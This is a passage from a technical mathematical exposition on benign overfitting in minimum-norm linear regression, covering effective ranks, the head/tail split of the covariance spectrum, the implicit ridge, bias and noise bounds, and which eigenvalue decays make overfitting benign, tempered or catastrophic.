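The number $h_i$ equals $\lambda_i\,z_i^\top A^{-1}z_i = v_i^\top Pv_i$, where $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the span of the training inputs. So $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the squared length of $v_i$ that lies in that span. The span has $n$ dimensions, so the $h_i$ add up to $n$.

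By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction that multiplies $h_i^2$ is at least $1/\lVert z_i\rVert^2$, or about $1/n$. It equals $1/\lVert z_i\rVert^2$ if $A_{-i}$ is a multiple of the identity. Hence, approximately,

$$\mathrm{tr}(C) \ge \frac1n\sum_ih_i^2, \qquad \sum_ih_i = n .$$

The total of the $h_i$ is fixed, so the sum of their squares is small only if that total is spread thinly over many directions. If $N$ directions share it equally, each $h_i$ is $n/N$ and the right-hand side is $n/N$. With $p$ directions of nonzero variance, the right-hand side is at least $n/p$ for any spectrum. If there are as many directions as samples, every $h_i$ is 1 and the noise error is at least about $\sigma^2$. Fitting noise exactly can therefore be harmless only if there are many more directions than samples.

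In the running example, $h_i$ is about 0.95 for each of the five large directions and about 0.0098 for each of the 20,000 small ones. In the harmful problem with 400 equal eigenvalues, each $h_i$ averages one half, and the lower bound is $400\times0.25/200 = 0.5$. The actual noise error is $1.005\sigma^2$, about twice the bound, because the Gram matrix in that problem is far from a multiple of the identity.

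### The cost of a head direction

Suppose first that there is only one head direction, and replace the tail Gram matrix by $S_kI$, where $S_k$ is the tail trace. Then $q_i$ is $\lambda_i\lVert z_i\rVert^2/S_k$, or about $n\lambda_i/S_k$, and the direction contributes approximately

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+S_k/n}\right)^2$$

to the trace. If $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $S_k/n$, this is close to $1/n$ and hardly depends on $\lambda_i$ any more. A larger variance makes mistakes in the weight more expensive, but it also makes the weight easier to estimate, and the two effects cancel. In the running example $S_5/n$ is 0.05, so a direction with eigenvalue 1 contributes about 0.91 times $1/200$.

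Several head directions complicate the argument. When one deletes direction $i$, the other $k-1$ head directions remain in $A_{-i}$ and give it up to $k-1$ very large eigenvalues. It is then not close to a multiple of the identity. Bartlett and colleagues get around this by using different bounds for the numerator and the denominator of

$$\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert^2}{(z_i^\top u_i)^2} .$$

A lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $A_{-i}$ is enough to bound the numerator from above. That eigenvalue is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of the tail Gram matrix, which is at least $S_k/c$ if $r_k \ge bn$. The numerator is therefore at most $c^2\lVert z_i\rVert^2/S_k^2$.

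For the denominator they ignore the few dimensions in which $A_{-i}$ may be huge. Its $n-k$ smallest eigenvalues are all at most $cS_k$. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the span of the corresponding eigenvectors. Then

$$z_i^\top u_i \ge \frac{\lVert\Pi z_i\rVert^2}{cS_k} .$$

Because $z_i$ is independent of $A_{-i}$, it has no tendency to point into the $k$ ignored dimensions, and $\lVert\Pi z_i\rVert^2$ is about $n-k$. The tail trace cancels when one combines the two bounds:

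$$\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert^2}{(z_i^\top u_i)^2} \le c^4\,\frac{\lVert z_i\rVert^2}{\lVert\Pi z_i\rVert^4} \approx \frac{c^4n}{(n-k)^2} .$$

If $k$ is a small fraction of $n$, this is a constant times $1/n$. Since $h_i$ is at most 1, the $k$ head directions together contribute at most a constant times $k/n$. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) gets the same figure by comparing the head with ordinary regression on $k$ features, whose noise error is also of order $\sigma^2k/n$.

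### The cost of the tail

For an upper bound on the tail there is no need to isolate single directions. Adding the head to the tail Gram matrix cannot lower any eigenvalue, so every eigenvalue of $A$ is at least $S_k/c$. It follows that

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2\,z_i^\top A^{-2}z_i \le \frac{c^2}{S_k^2}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2\lVert z_i\rVert^2 \approx \frac{c^2\,n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{S_k^2} = \frac{c^2n}{R_k} .$$

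The approximate step replaces each $\lVert z_i\rVert^2$ by its mean, $n$. Each tail direction contributes $n$ squared standard normal variables to the sum, so a Bernstein-type inequality shows that the sum is within a constant factor of its mean, except with probability exponentially small in $n$.

Adding the two parts gives the upper bound, with a new constant $c$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(C) \le c\left(\frac kn+\frac n{R_k}\right) .$$

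In the running example, one small direction contributes about $200\times0.0005^2/10^2 = 5\times10^{-7}$. A large direction contributes about $1/200$, which is 10,000 times as much. All 20,000 small directions together contribute about 0.01, less than the 0.025 from the five large ones.

The proof's constants are unknown in general, but we can work them out for this example. The eigenvalues of the tail Gram matrix lie roughly between 0.81 and 1.21 times the tail trace, so the argument for the head introduces a factor of $(1.21/0.81)^2$, about 2.2, and the argument for the tail introduces a factor of $1/0.81^2$, about 1.5. The upper bound is then about $0.07\sigma^2$, roughly twice the true error. The theorem's constants must hold for every spectrum with $r_k \ge bn$, including those for which the eigenvalues of the tail Gram matrix are much less even.

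Tsigler and Bartlett later extended the upper bound to features whose coordinates need not be independent. They require the condition number of the tail Gram matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, to be at most $L$ with high probability. The bound then grows by a factor of $L^2$. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) instead starts from exact asymptotic formulas for the error and simplifies them.

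### The matching lower bound

An upper bound could greatly overestimate the noise error, so Bartlett and colleagues also prove that the error cannot be much smaller than their bound. They start from the Cauchy–Schwarz step above, which shows that direction $i$ contributes at least $h_i^2/\lVert z_i\rVert^2$. Since $h_i$ increases with $q_i$, they only need to bound $q_i$ from below.

The projection argument does this too, and it works for every spectrum. Whatever the effective rank, the largest eigenvalue of the tail Gram matrix is at most $c\,(S_k+n\lambda_{k+1})$ with high probability. For every direction $i$, and every $k$ up to a small fraction of $n$, the cost is therefore at least

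$$\frac1{cn}\left(1+\frac{S_k+n\lambda_{k+1}}{n\lambda_i}\right)^{-2} ,$$

again with high probability and with a new constant.

If $r_k < bn$ for some $k$, then $S_k < bn\lambda_{k+1}$. The first $k+1$ directions all have $\lambda_i \ge \lambda_{k+1}$, so the bracket is at most $2+b$ for each of them. Each direction therefore contributes at least a constant times $1/n$, and together they contribute at least a constant times $(k+1)/n$. If $r_k$ is still below $bn$ when $k$ reaches a fixed fraction of $n$, the noise error is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$. This proves the case $k^\ast \ge n/c_1$ of the theorem.

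If instead $r_k \ge bn$, the tail trace outweighs $n\lambda_{k+1}$, and the lower bound for direction $i$ is a constant times the smaller of

$$\frac1n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n\lambda_i^2}{S_k^2} .$$

The upper bound contains the same two expressions, $1/n$ for a head direction and $n\lambda_i^2/S_k^2$ for a tail direction.

Each of these lower bounds can fail with some small probability, and there may be infinitely many directions, so we can't require all the bounds to hold at once. We can still bound the sum over directions from below. If each of a list of non-negative random numbers exceeds its own threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$, then their sum is at least half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

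To see why, let $E$ be the event that the sum falls short of this half, and suppose $E$ had probability above $2\delta$. Each number misses its threshold with probability at most $\delta$, so each would exceed its threshold on more than half of $E$. The average of the sum over $E$ would then be more than half the total of the thresholds, which contradicts the definition of $E$.

### Why the cut belongs at $k^\ast$

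The two error contributions, $1/n$ in the head and $n\lambda_i^2/S_k^2$ in the tail, are equal when $\lambda_i = S_k/n$. A direction with a larger eigenvalue belongs in the head, where its contribution is smaller, and one with a smaller eigenvalue belongs in the tail for the same reason.

The split index places the cut at this point, up to the factor $b$. The first tail eigenvalue is at most $S_{k^\ast}/(bn)$ because $r_{k^\ast}$ is at least $bn$. Since $r_{k^\ast-1}$ is below $bn$, the recursion for $r_k$ shows that the last head eigenvalue is greater than $S_{k^\ast}/(bn)$. In the running example, $S_5/n$ is 0.05, far below the head eigenvalue of 1 and far above the tail eigenvalue of 0.0005.

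The next table shows what the formula gives for other cuts in this example.

| Cut after $k$ directions | $k/n$ | $n/R_k$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.449 | 4.449 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 1.661 | 1.681 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |

A cut before the fifth direction leaves a large eigenvalue in the tail. The tail Gram matrix is then badly conditioned, so the derivation does not apply, and the formula overstates the error by a factor of 50 or more. A later cut is valid but makes the estimate larger than necessary, because each extra direction adds $1/200$ in the head but would add only five ten-millionths in the tail. Bartlett and colleagues prove more generally that once $r_k$ exceeds $bn$, moving each further direction into the head increases $k/(b^2n)+n/R_k$.

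Several cuts can give valid bounds, but an upper bound from one cannot fall below a lower bound from another, because the smallest eigenvalue of the same matrix $A$ is within a constant factor of $S_k$ for every cut with $r_k \ge bn$ and $k$ a small fraction of $n$. All such cuts therefore have nearly the same tail trace, and the break-even point hardly moves. In the example, the tail trace falls only from 10 to 9.98 between $k = 5$ and $k = 50$.

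Tsigler and Bartlett showed that if one cuts at the first $k$ for which $r_k/n$ exceeds $b$, the ratio of the upper expression to the lower is at most the larger of $(2+b)^2$ and $(1+2/b)^2$. The best choice is $b = 1$, which makes the ratio at most 9. In the running example, the expressions are 0.0350 and 0.0346. But the theorem also multiplies each expression by an unspecified constant, so this does not bound the error itself to within a factor of 9.

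Lecué and Shang asked whether a different split could give a better bound. They let the head be any set of eigendirections, including one that has more than $n$ of them or depends on the true weights. Their upper bound covers all these choices under suitable conditions, but their lower bound shows that none improves on the top $k^\ast$ directions by more than a constant factor. The choice of split affects only the analysis, since the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator doesn't contain $k$.

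One can also write the estimate without a sharp cut. In *Deep learning* it takes the form

$$\frac{\sigma^2}n\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\tau$ is of the order of $S_{k^\ast}/n$. The noise error of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared norm of the coefficients, has the same form. For this reason, the tail trace divided by $n$ is known as the implicit ridge. With $\tau = 0.05$, the expression gives $0.0325\sigma^2$ in the running example, slightly closer to the value of 0.033 than the estimate with a cut.

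### Where the noise goes

The noise in the $n$ training responses forms a vector with squared length of about $n\sigma^2$. The $k$ head directions can reproduce only response vectors in a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the part of the noise in that subspace has, on average, a fraction $k/n$ of the total squared length. In the example, $k=5$ and $n=200$, so this part has an average squared length of $5\sigma^2$. It distorts the head weights, which shifts the 200 training predictions by a mean square of $0.025\sigma^2$. Because 200 samples are plenty for five directions, the distortion is about as large at new inputs as at the training inputs.

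The fit is exact, so the tail has to reproduce the other 195 parts. Lecué and Shang show that the tail weights are themselves a minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest vector that fits whatever the head leaves over. In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) say that this part of the noise is spread across the tail, where a new data point is almost orthogonal to the fitted weights.

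A short calculation makes this concrete. Let $x_j'$ be the tail part of the $j$th training input. If the tail Gram matrix is close to $S_kI$ and one neglects the small share of noise that the head takes up, the noise changes the tail weights by approximately

$$\frac1{S_k}\sum_{j=1}^n\varepsilon_j\,x_j' .$$

At a training input, say the first, the prediction changes by $\varepsilon_1\lVert x_1'\rVert^2/S_k$ plus the contributions of the other samples. Since $\lVert x_1'\rVert^2$ is close to $S_k$, this is roughly $\varepsilon_1$, as an exact fit requires.

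At a new input with tail part $x'$, there is no such matching term. Only the inner products $x_j'^\top x'$ with the training inputs are left. Each has a typical size of $S_k/\sqrt{R_k}$, and the signs are random, so the $n$ terms mostly cancel. The prediction changes by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{S_k}\,\sqrt n\,\frac{S_k}{\sqrt{R_k}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac n{R_k}} .$$

Squaring this gives the theorem's tail term, $\sigma^2n/R_k$. In the example, the typical inner product is 0.07. Two hundred of them with random signs add up to about 1, and multiplying by $\sigma/10$ gives $0.1\sigma$. The weights that reproduce noise of size $\sigma$ at every training input therefore change a new prediction by only a tenth as much.

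The tail weights that fit the noise are large, but they are nearly perpendicular to a typical new input, so they barely change its prediction. Their squared length is about $n\sigma^2/S_k$, which is $20\sigma^2$ in the example, and the tail part of a new input has a squared length of about 10. If the two vectors were parallel, the prediction would be wrong by about $14\sigma$. The error is only $0.1\sigma$ because the cosine of the angle between them is typically $1/\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or about 0.007.

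Lecué and Shang count the tail's noise error as part of the error due to overfitting. An estimator that set all tail weights to zero would not have this error. Ordinary least squares on the five important directions already has a noise error of about $0.026\sigma^2$, so fitting the remaining noise exactly adds only about 1 per cent of the noise variance.

### Why the bound needs both effective ranks

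The smaller rank, $r_k$, determines where the tail starts because a single strong direction can spoil the tail Gram matrix. The condition $r_k \ge bn$ ensures that no direction has more than a fraction $1/(bn)$ of the tail's total variance.

When no tail direction dominates, the error from fitted noise depends on all the tail eigenvalues. Each direction contributes in proportion to $\lambda_i^2$, and the sum of these squares divided by $S_k^2$ is $1/R_k$. An estimate based only on the largest eigenvalue would be much less accurate.

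The spectrum with one eigenvalue equal to 1 and a million equal to 0.0001 shows both roles. It has $r_0 = 101$ and $R_0$ of about 10,100.

With 50 samples, $r_0$ is just above $2n$, so for $b = 2$ there is no head. The estimate $n/R_0$ of the damage is 0.005, and the approximation of Hastie and colleagues gives 0.002. Using the smaller rank, $n/r_0$, would give 0.5, which is more than two hundred times that approximation.

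With 2,000 samples, $r_0$ is far below $n$, so the large eigenvalue has to go into the head. The estimate is then $1/2{,}000+2{,}000/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.0025$, which agrees with the approximation of Hastie and colleagues. Leaving that eigenvalue in the tail would give $n/R_0 = 0.2$, which is about 80 times too large.

For the noise error to vanish, $R_{k^\ast}$ has to grow faster than the sample size. The test $r_k \ge bn$ doesn't guarantee this. Since $R_k$ is at least $r_k$, passing the test ensures only that the tail term $n/R_k$ is at most $1/b$, a constant. The harmful problem has 400 equal eigenvalues and 200 samples, so $r_0 = R_0 = 2n$. If $b$ is at most 2, then $k^\ast = 0$ and the estimated noise error is $200/400$, or half, of the noise variance. If $b$ is greater than 2, no cut passes the test, and the theorem's other case applies. Either way, the noise error is at least a constant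 fraction of $\sigma^2$, even as the number of equal eigenvalues and the number of samples grow in proportion.

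## What happens to the signal while the noise is absorbed?

A tail of high effective rank makes fitted noise harmless but also suppresses the signal in the same way. The identity covariance is the extreme case. With 200 samples and 20,005 features, the fitted noise adds almost nothing to the prediction error. But the noise-free estimate $P\theta^\ast$, the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs, keeps on average only a fraction $n/p$ of $\theta^\ast$, or 1 per cent.

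Multiplying the estimate by 100 would give its component along $\theta^\ast$ the right size, but it would also enlarge the component perpendicular to $\theta^\ast$. The squared error would rise from $0.99\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2$ to about $99\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2$.

The same conflict arises for other covariances. It can be expressed with the numbers $h_i$ from the noise calculation, which measure how much of each $v_i$ lies in that span. If the only nonzero true weight is $\theta_i^\ast$, its noise-free estimate is $h_i\theta_i^\ast$, so good recovery requires an $h_i$ close to 1. The $h_i$ always add up to $n$, but the noise is harmless only if the sum of the $h_i^2$ is much smaller than $n$. Both requirements can be met only if the signal lies in far fewer than $n$ directions with $h_i$ close to 1, and the rest of the total is spread over many more than $n$ other directions.

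### The 2019 bound on the bias

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues bounds the bias, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$c\,\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}},\ \frac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right) .$$

The proof is short. The matrix $I-P$ sends every training input to zero, so $(I-P)\hat\Sigma(I-P) = 0$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance. Subtracting this from the formula for the bias changes nothing, and therefore

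$$\theta^{\ast\top}(I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)\,\theta^\ast = \theta^{\ast\top}(I-P)(\Sigma-\hat\Sigma)(I-P)\,\theta^\ast \le \lVert\Sigma-\hat\Sigma\rVert\,\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2 .$$

The Koltchinskii–Lounici theorem completes the argument by bounding the error of the sample covariance. The interpolator misses the signal only in directions where the sample has no variance, and if the sample covariance is accurate, new inputs have little variance in those directions either.

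If $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1$ stays bounded, the bound goes to zero when $r_0/n$ does. So the effective rank of the whole covariance must be small compared with $n$, while the effective rank of the tail must be large. The running example satisfies both conditions, with $r_0 = 15$, $n = 200$ and $r_5 = 20{,}000$. The identity covariance fails the first because $r_0 = p$.

The bound can be very loose. In the running example, the sample covariance has an error of about 0.4, so the upper bound on the bias is about 0.4 for a coefficient of 1 on one of the five large directions. The approximation of Hastie and colleagues gives an actual bias of 0.0024.

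Bartlett and colleagues also give a partial lower bound. For any covariance, any given length of $\theta^\ast$ and large enough $n$, some $\theta^\ast$ of that length has an excess risk of at least a constant times $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1$, with probability at least one quarter, whenever

$$\frac{r_0}{n\log(1+r_0)} \ge a_2 .$$

Here $a_2$ is a universal constant, the data are Gaussian, and the noise variance is $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1$. The upper bound requires $r_0$ to be much smaller than $n$, but the lower bound applies only when $r_0$ is at least of order $n\log n$. If $r_0 = n$, for example, neither bound applies. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, describe this logarithmic gap and add that the lower bound concerns only the worst signal for each covariance.

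### Where the implicit ridge comes from

A sharper analysis has to follow the head and the tail separately. Let $X_{\le k}$ and $X_{>k}$ be the parts of the data matrix in the head and in the tail, and suppose that someone has already chosen head weights $\beta$. The tail must then fit the remainder $\mathbf y - X_{\le k}\beta$ exactly. The shortest tail weights that do so have squared length

$$(\mathbf y - X_{\le k}\beta)^\top A_k^{-1}(\mathbf y - X_{\le k}\beta), \qquad A_k = X_{>k}X_{>k}^\top .$$

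The minimum-norm interpolator makes the total squared length as small as possible, so its head weights minimise this expression plus $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. Up to this point the calculation, which Lecué and Shang use as their starting point, is exact. Now replace the tail Gram matrix $A_k$ by $S_kI$, the tail trace times the identity. After multiplication by $S_k/n$, the head weights minimise

$$\frac1n\,\lVert\mathbf y - X_{\le k}\beta\rVert^2 + \frac{S_k}{n}\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

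On the head, minimum-norm interpolation is ridge regression with an implicit penalty of $\tau = S_k/n$. The tail can fit whatever the head leaves unexplained, and it needs smaller weights to do so when the tail trace $S_k$ is larger. Leaving signal out of the head therefore adds little to the norm when the tail trace is large.

When there are many more samples than head directions, the head features are nearly uncorrelated in the sample, and ridge regression multiplies each coefficient by about $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. In the running example, $\tau = 10/200 = 0.05$, so a coefficient of 1 on a large direction shrinks to about 0.95.

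### The cost of signal in the head and in the tail

Tsigler and Bartlett prove a bound on the bias that reflects this shrinkage. If the condition number of the tail Gram matrix is at most a constant, then with high probability the bias is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\,\theta_i^{\ast2} + \left(\frac{S_k}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\theta_i^{\ast2}}{\lambda_i} .$$

The first sum is the entire variance of the tail's contribution to the response, so the bound counts all the signal in the tail as error. The second sum is the error from shrinking the head coefficients. When $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\tau$, the estimate falls short of $\theta_i^\ast$ by about $\tau\theta_i^\ast/\lambda_i$. Squaring this and multiplying by $\lambda_i$ gives $\tau^2\theta_i^{\ast2}/\lambda_i$. A larger variance therefore reduces the error from shrinkage in a head direction, whereas the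 error from noise there stays near $\sigma^2/n$.

In the running example, a unit coefficient on a large direction adds about $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the prediction error, which is 0.25 per cent of the variance it explains. A unit coefficient on a small direction adds only about 0.0005, but that is nearly all the variance it explains.

Both sums are limits of one expression,

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i^{\ast2}\left(\frac{\tau}{\lambda_i+\tau}\right)^2 ,$$

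which is the counterpart of the smooth formula for the noise. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the version with a cut is at most four times this one if the cut comes at the first $k$ for which $r_k$ exceeds $n$.

The interpolator predicts slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the tail signal. The tail signal acts as extra noise in the responses when the head weights are fitted, which distorts them. If the tail signal in the example has a variance of 1, a predictor that ignores it has an error of 1, while the approximation of Hastie and colleagues gives 1.013 for the interpolator. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) finds the same division of roles between directions for other norms and calls the part of the signal in the interpolating directions "simply lost".

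The implicit ridge also removes the logarithm from the 2019 lower bound. Suppose $r_0 \ge an$ for some constant $a$, and let the noise variance be $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1$ as before. The head contributes at most $k^\ast$ to $r_0$, because none of its eigenvalues exceeds $\lambda_1$.

- If $k^\ast \ge an/2$, the fitted noise alone costs at least a constant fraction of $\sigma^2$.
- If $k^\ast < an/2$, the tail contributes at least $an/2$, so the implicit ridge is at least $a\lambda_1/2$. A signal that lies entirely along $v_1$ then loses a constant fraction of its variance.

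In both cases the excess risk stays of order $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1$ for some signal, so the condition $r_0/n \to 0$ is necessary in the worst case over signals.

### Adding or subtracting a penalty

Someone who uses ridge regression openly adds a penalty $\nu\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors. This adds $\nu$ to every eigenvalue of the tail Gram matrix, so the head faces a total ridge of $(\nu+S_k)/n$. Tsigler and Bartlett adjust the smaller effective rank to match:

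$$\rho_k = \frac{\nu+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{n\,\lambda_{k+1}} .$$

Without a penalty, $\rho_k = r_k/n$. The recommended cutoff is a $k$ where $\rho_k is of constant order or, if $\rho_k$ jumps past that level, the first $k$ where it is larger. In the running example, $\rho_4 = 0.055$ and $\rho_5 = 100$, so the cutoff is $k = 5$.

A penalty can substitute for a well-conditioned tail when the spectrum lacks one. If the eigenvalues are $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$, then $r_k = 2$ for every $k$, and no cut gives a well-conditioned tail. With 200 samples, a penalty of only 0.1 raises $\rho_{10}$ to about 1. The noise error is then about $0.06\sigma^2$. The method loses the signal in the directions after the tenth, which have a total variance of 0.001, and the fit is no longer exact. Tsigler and Bartlett give a sequence of exponentially decaying spectra for which a penalty as small as $n e^{-n^{1/3}}$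 is enough for the error to vanish.

If the tail already has a high effective rank, a small penalty changes little. They prove that, for independent features, every penalty between zero and the tail trace gives the same bounds up to constant factors. The next table applies the smooth formulas to the running example, where the tail trace is 10. The fourth row uses a penalty above that range, and the last row uses a negative penalty.

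| Penalty $\nu$ | Total ridge | Cost of a unit coefficient on a large direction | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0023 | $0.033\sigma^2$ |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.0027 | $0.031\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0083 | $0.023\sigma^2$ |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.26 | $0.006\sigma^2$ |
| −5 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | $0.062\sigma^2$ |

A penalty of 200 raises $\rho_0$ above 1, so even the five large directions belong to the tail, and the estimator loses a quarter of their signal.

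A negative penalty cancels part of the implicit ridge. It must leave the tail Gram matrix positive definite, so in the example $\nu$ must stay above about −8. In the 195 dimensions of the response that the tail dominates, the Gram eigenvalues are near 10, so setting $\nu = -5$ makes the fitted values about $10/5 = 2$ times the observed ones. This roughly quadruples the tail's share of the noise error, but the head shrinks only half as much. If each of the five large directions has a coefficient of 1, the negative penalty reduces the overall error when $\sigma^2$ is below roughly a quarter.

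The gain can be much larger when the tail has far more directions. For $k$ equal large eigenvalues and $p$ equal small ones, Tsigler and Bartlett find a negative penalty that leaves the noise error unchanged up to a constant and multiplies the bias from shrinking the head by about $n^2/(kp)$. This factor is 0.4 in the running example, but it would be 0.004 with two million small directions. The upper bound on the error with the negative penalty can then fall below the lower bound with zero penalty, which proves that exact interpolation is not the best choice in such a problem. The difference matters only when the noise is low, since otherwise the noise error outweighs the bias.

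### Benign for a covariance or for a problem

Tsigler and Bartlett's lower bound applies to the bias averaged over random signs of the true coefficients. Averaging removes the interactions between coefficients, which might make the bias smaller for a particular choice of signs. Lecué and Shang prove a lower bound without this averaging for Gaussian data. If $k^\ast < n/4$ and $n$ is large enough, the expected excess risk for every $\theta^\ast$ is at least a constant times the largest of the four terms above (two for noise and two for signal), all computed at $k^\ast$.

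Since their upper bound has the same form, they call overfitting benign for the pair $(\Sigma, \theta^\ast)$ when $k^\ast/n$ and $n/R_{k^\ast}$ go to zero, $n\lambda_1$ is at least the tail trace, and

$$\sum_{i>k^\ast}\lambda_i\,\theta_i^{\ast2} \to 0, \qquad \left(\frac{S_{k^\ast}}{n}\right)^2\sum_{i\le k^\ast}\frac{\theta_i^{\ast2}}{\lambda_i} \to 0 .$$

Lecué and Shang call this condition almost necessary and sufficient. Bartlett and colleagues had instead defined a benign covariance using only its spectrum, requiring that $r_0/n$, $k^\ast/n$ and $n/R_{k^\ast}$ all go to zero.

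The difference is where the signal lies relative to the eigenvectors, and the spectrum does not determine this. The next table uses the covariance of the running example and compares three noise-free signals. Each signal has a variance of 1, so a predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| Position of the signal | $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2$ | Error | 2019 bound, without its constant |
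|---|---|---|---|
| One large direction | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.27 |
| A random direction in all 20,005 dimensions | 1,334 | 0.68 | 365 |
| The small directions only | 2,000 | 1.01 | 548 |

The tail has two thirds of the total variance, so a random direction has two thirds of its variance there, and the interpolator loses that share.

An analyst can use the spectral definition to tell whether interpolation will work for every signal with bounded $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2\lambda_1$, but it gives no guarantee for signals whose norm grows. Suppose that $n$ grows while the five large eigenvalues stay at 1 and $n^2/2$ small ones share a total variance of 10. Setting $n = 200$ gives the running example. This covariance is benign, but a tail signal with a variance of 1 has a squared norm of $n^2/20$, and the interpolator never learns it. Liu and Xia therefore call the spectral conditions a surrogate for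 benign regression rather than a definition of it.

The spectral conditions are still necessary for most problems of interest. Suppose that the noise variance is fixed and both noise terms vanish, but $r_0/n$ does not. The implicit ridge then remains at least a fixed fraction of $\lambda_1$, and by the lower bound of Lecué and Shang, the error from any signal is at least a constant fraction of that signal's variance. Overfitting can be benign in that case only if the signal's variance tends to zero. For any other signal, the covariance must first be benign (the next section describes which eigenvalue sequences qualify), and the condition on the pair then determines whether the signal lies where the interpolator can recover it.

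Since the best cut depends only on the covariance, Lecué and Shang conclude that the interpolator does no feature learning, meaning that it does not identify the directions that best predict the response. If the signal does not already lie mainly in the high-variance directions, an earlier step has to construct features whose high-variance directions contain most of it.

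## Which covariance spectra allow benign overfitting?

A covariance is benign when $k^\ast/n$, $n/R_{k^\ast}$ and $r_0/n$ all go to zero. The first two are the noise terms, and they go to zero only if the eigenvalues fall slowly, but $r_0/n$ goes to zero only if the eigenvalues do not fall too slowly.

A flat spectrum is the simplest example of the conflict. If $p$ eigenvalues equal 1 and $p$ is at least $bn$, then $r_0/n = p/n$ and $n/R_0 = n/p$. These ratios are reciprocals, so they cannot both go to zero, however $p$ grows with $n$.

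### How fast the tail rank can grow

Suppose the covariance stays the same as $n$ grows and has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues with a finite sum. Then $r_0$ is fixed, so $r_0/n$ goes to zero. The condition on the tail is harder to meet. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if $r_k$ increases with $k$, then $k^\ast/n$ goes to zero exactly when $r_k/k$ goes to infinity, meaning that the tail rank $r_k$ grows faster than the number $k$ of directions left out.

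The finite total limits this growth. Moving one more eigenvalue out of the tail changes the tail trace $S_k$ to

$$S_{k+1} = S_k - \lambda_{k+1} = S_k\left(1-\frac1{r_k}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_k = S_0\prod_{i<k}\left(1-\frac1{r_i}\right) .$$

The eigenvalues have a finite sum, so the tail trace goes to zero. The product of the factors $1 - 1/r_i$ must then also go to zero, which happens only if the sum of the $1/r_i$ is infinite. This rules out growth like $k^{1.01}$ or $k\ln^2 k$, whose reciprocals have a finite sum, but allows growth like $k\ln k$, whose reciprocals do not. A fixed infinite spectrum can therefore be benign only if $r_k$ grows faster than $k$ but hardly faster than $k\ln k$.

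### Power laws and exponential decay

Most familiar spectra fall outside this window. For a power law $\lambda_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, replacing sums by integrals gives

$$S_k \approx \frac{k^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}, \qquad r_k \approx \frac{k}{\alpha-1}, \qquad R_k \approx \frac{2\alpha-1}{(\alpha-1)^2}\,k .$$

The condition $r_k \ge bn$ first holds near $k^\ast = b(\alpha-1)n$, so the number of directions in the head is proportional to the sample size. More data therefore does not reduce the ratio $k^\ast/n$, which stays at about a tenth when $\alpha = 1.1$ and $b = 1$. The tail term does not vanish either, since $R_{k^\ast}$ is also proportional to $n$.

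Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, named the two ways overfitting can fail to be benign. Overfitting is tempered if the excess risk tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. Power-law spectra give tempered overfitting, with a limiting excess risk of $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$.

Exponential decay is worse. If the eigenvalues halve at every step, $r_k$ stays at 2, so no cut passes the test and $k^\ast$ is infinite. The noise error is about $138\sigma^2$ for 200 samples and grows in proportion to $n$, according to the approximation of Hastie and colleagues. Mallinar and colleagues find that overfitting is already catastrophic for $\lambda_i = i^{-\ln i}$, which falls faster than any power law but more slowly than any exponential.

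A single limit separates the three outcomes. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, compare the interpolator with ridge regression at its best penalty and take the largest ratio of their errors over all signals. Their analysis relies on the same kind of closed-form approximation. For a fixed infinite spectrum, they show that the ratio tends to

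- 1 if $k/r_k$ goes to zero (benign),
- a finite number above 1 if $k/r_k$ tends to a positive constant (tempered),
- infinity if $k/r_k$ goes to infinity (catastrophic).

For a power-law spectrum with exponent $\alpha$, the ratio $k/r_k$ tends to $\alpha-1$, so interpolating noise does little harm when $\alpha$ is close to 1, and the harm increases steadily with $\alpha$.

### The boundary case in infinite dimensions

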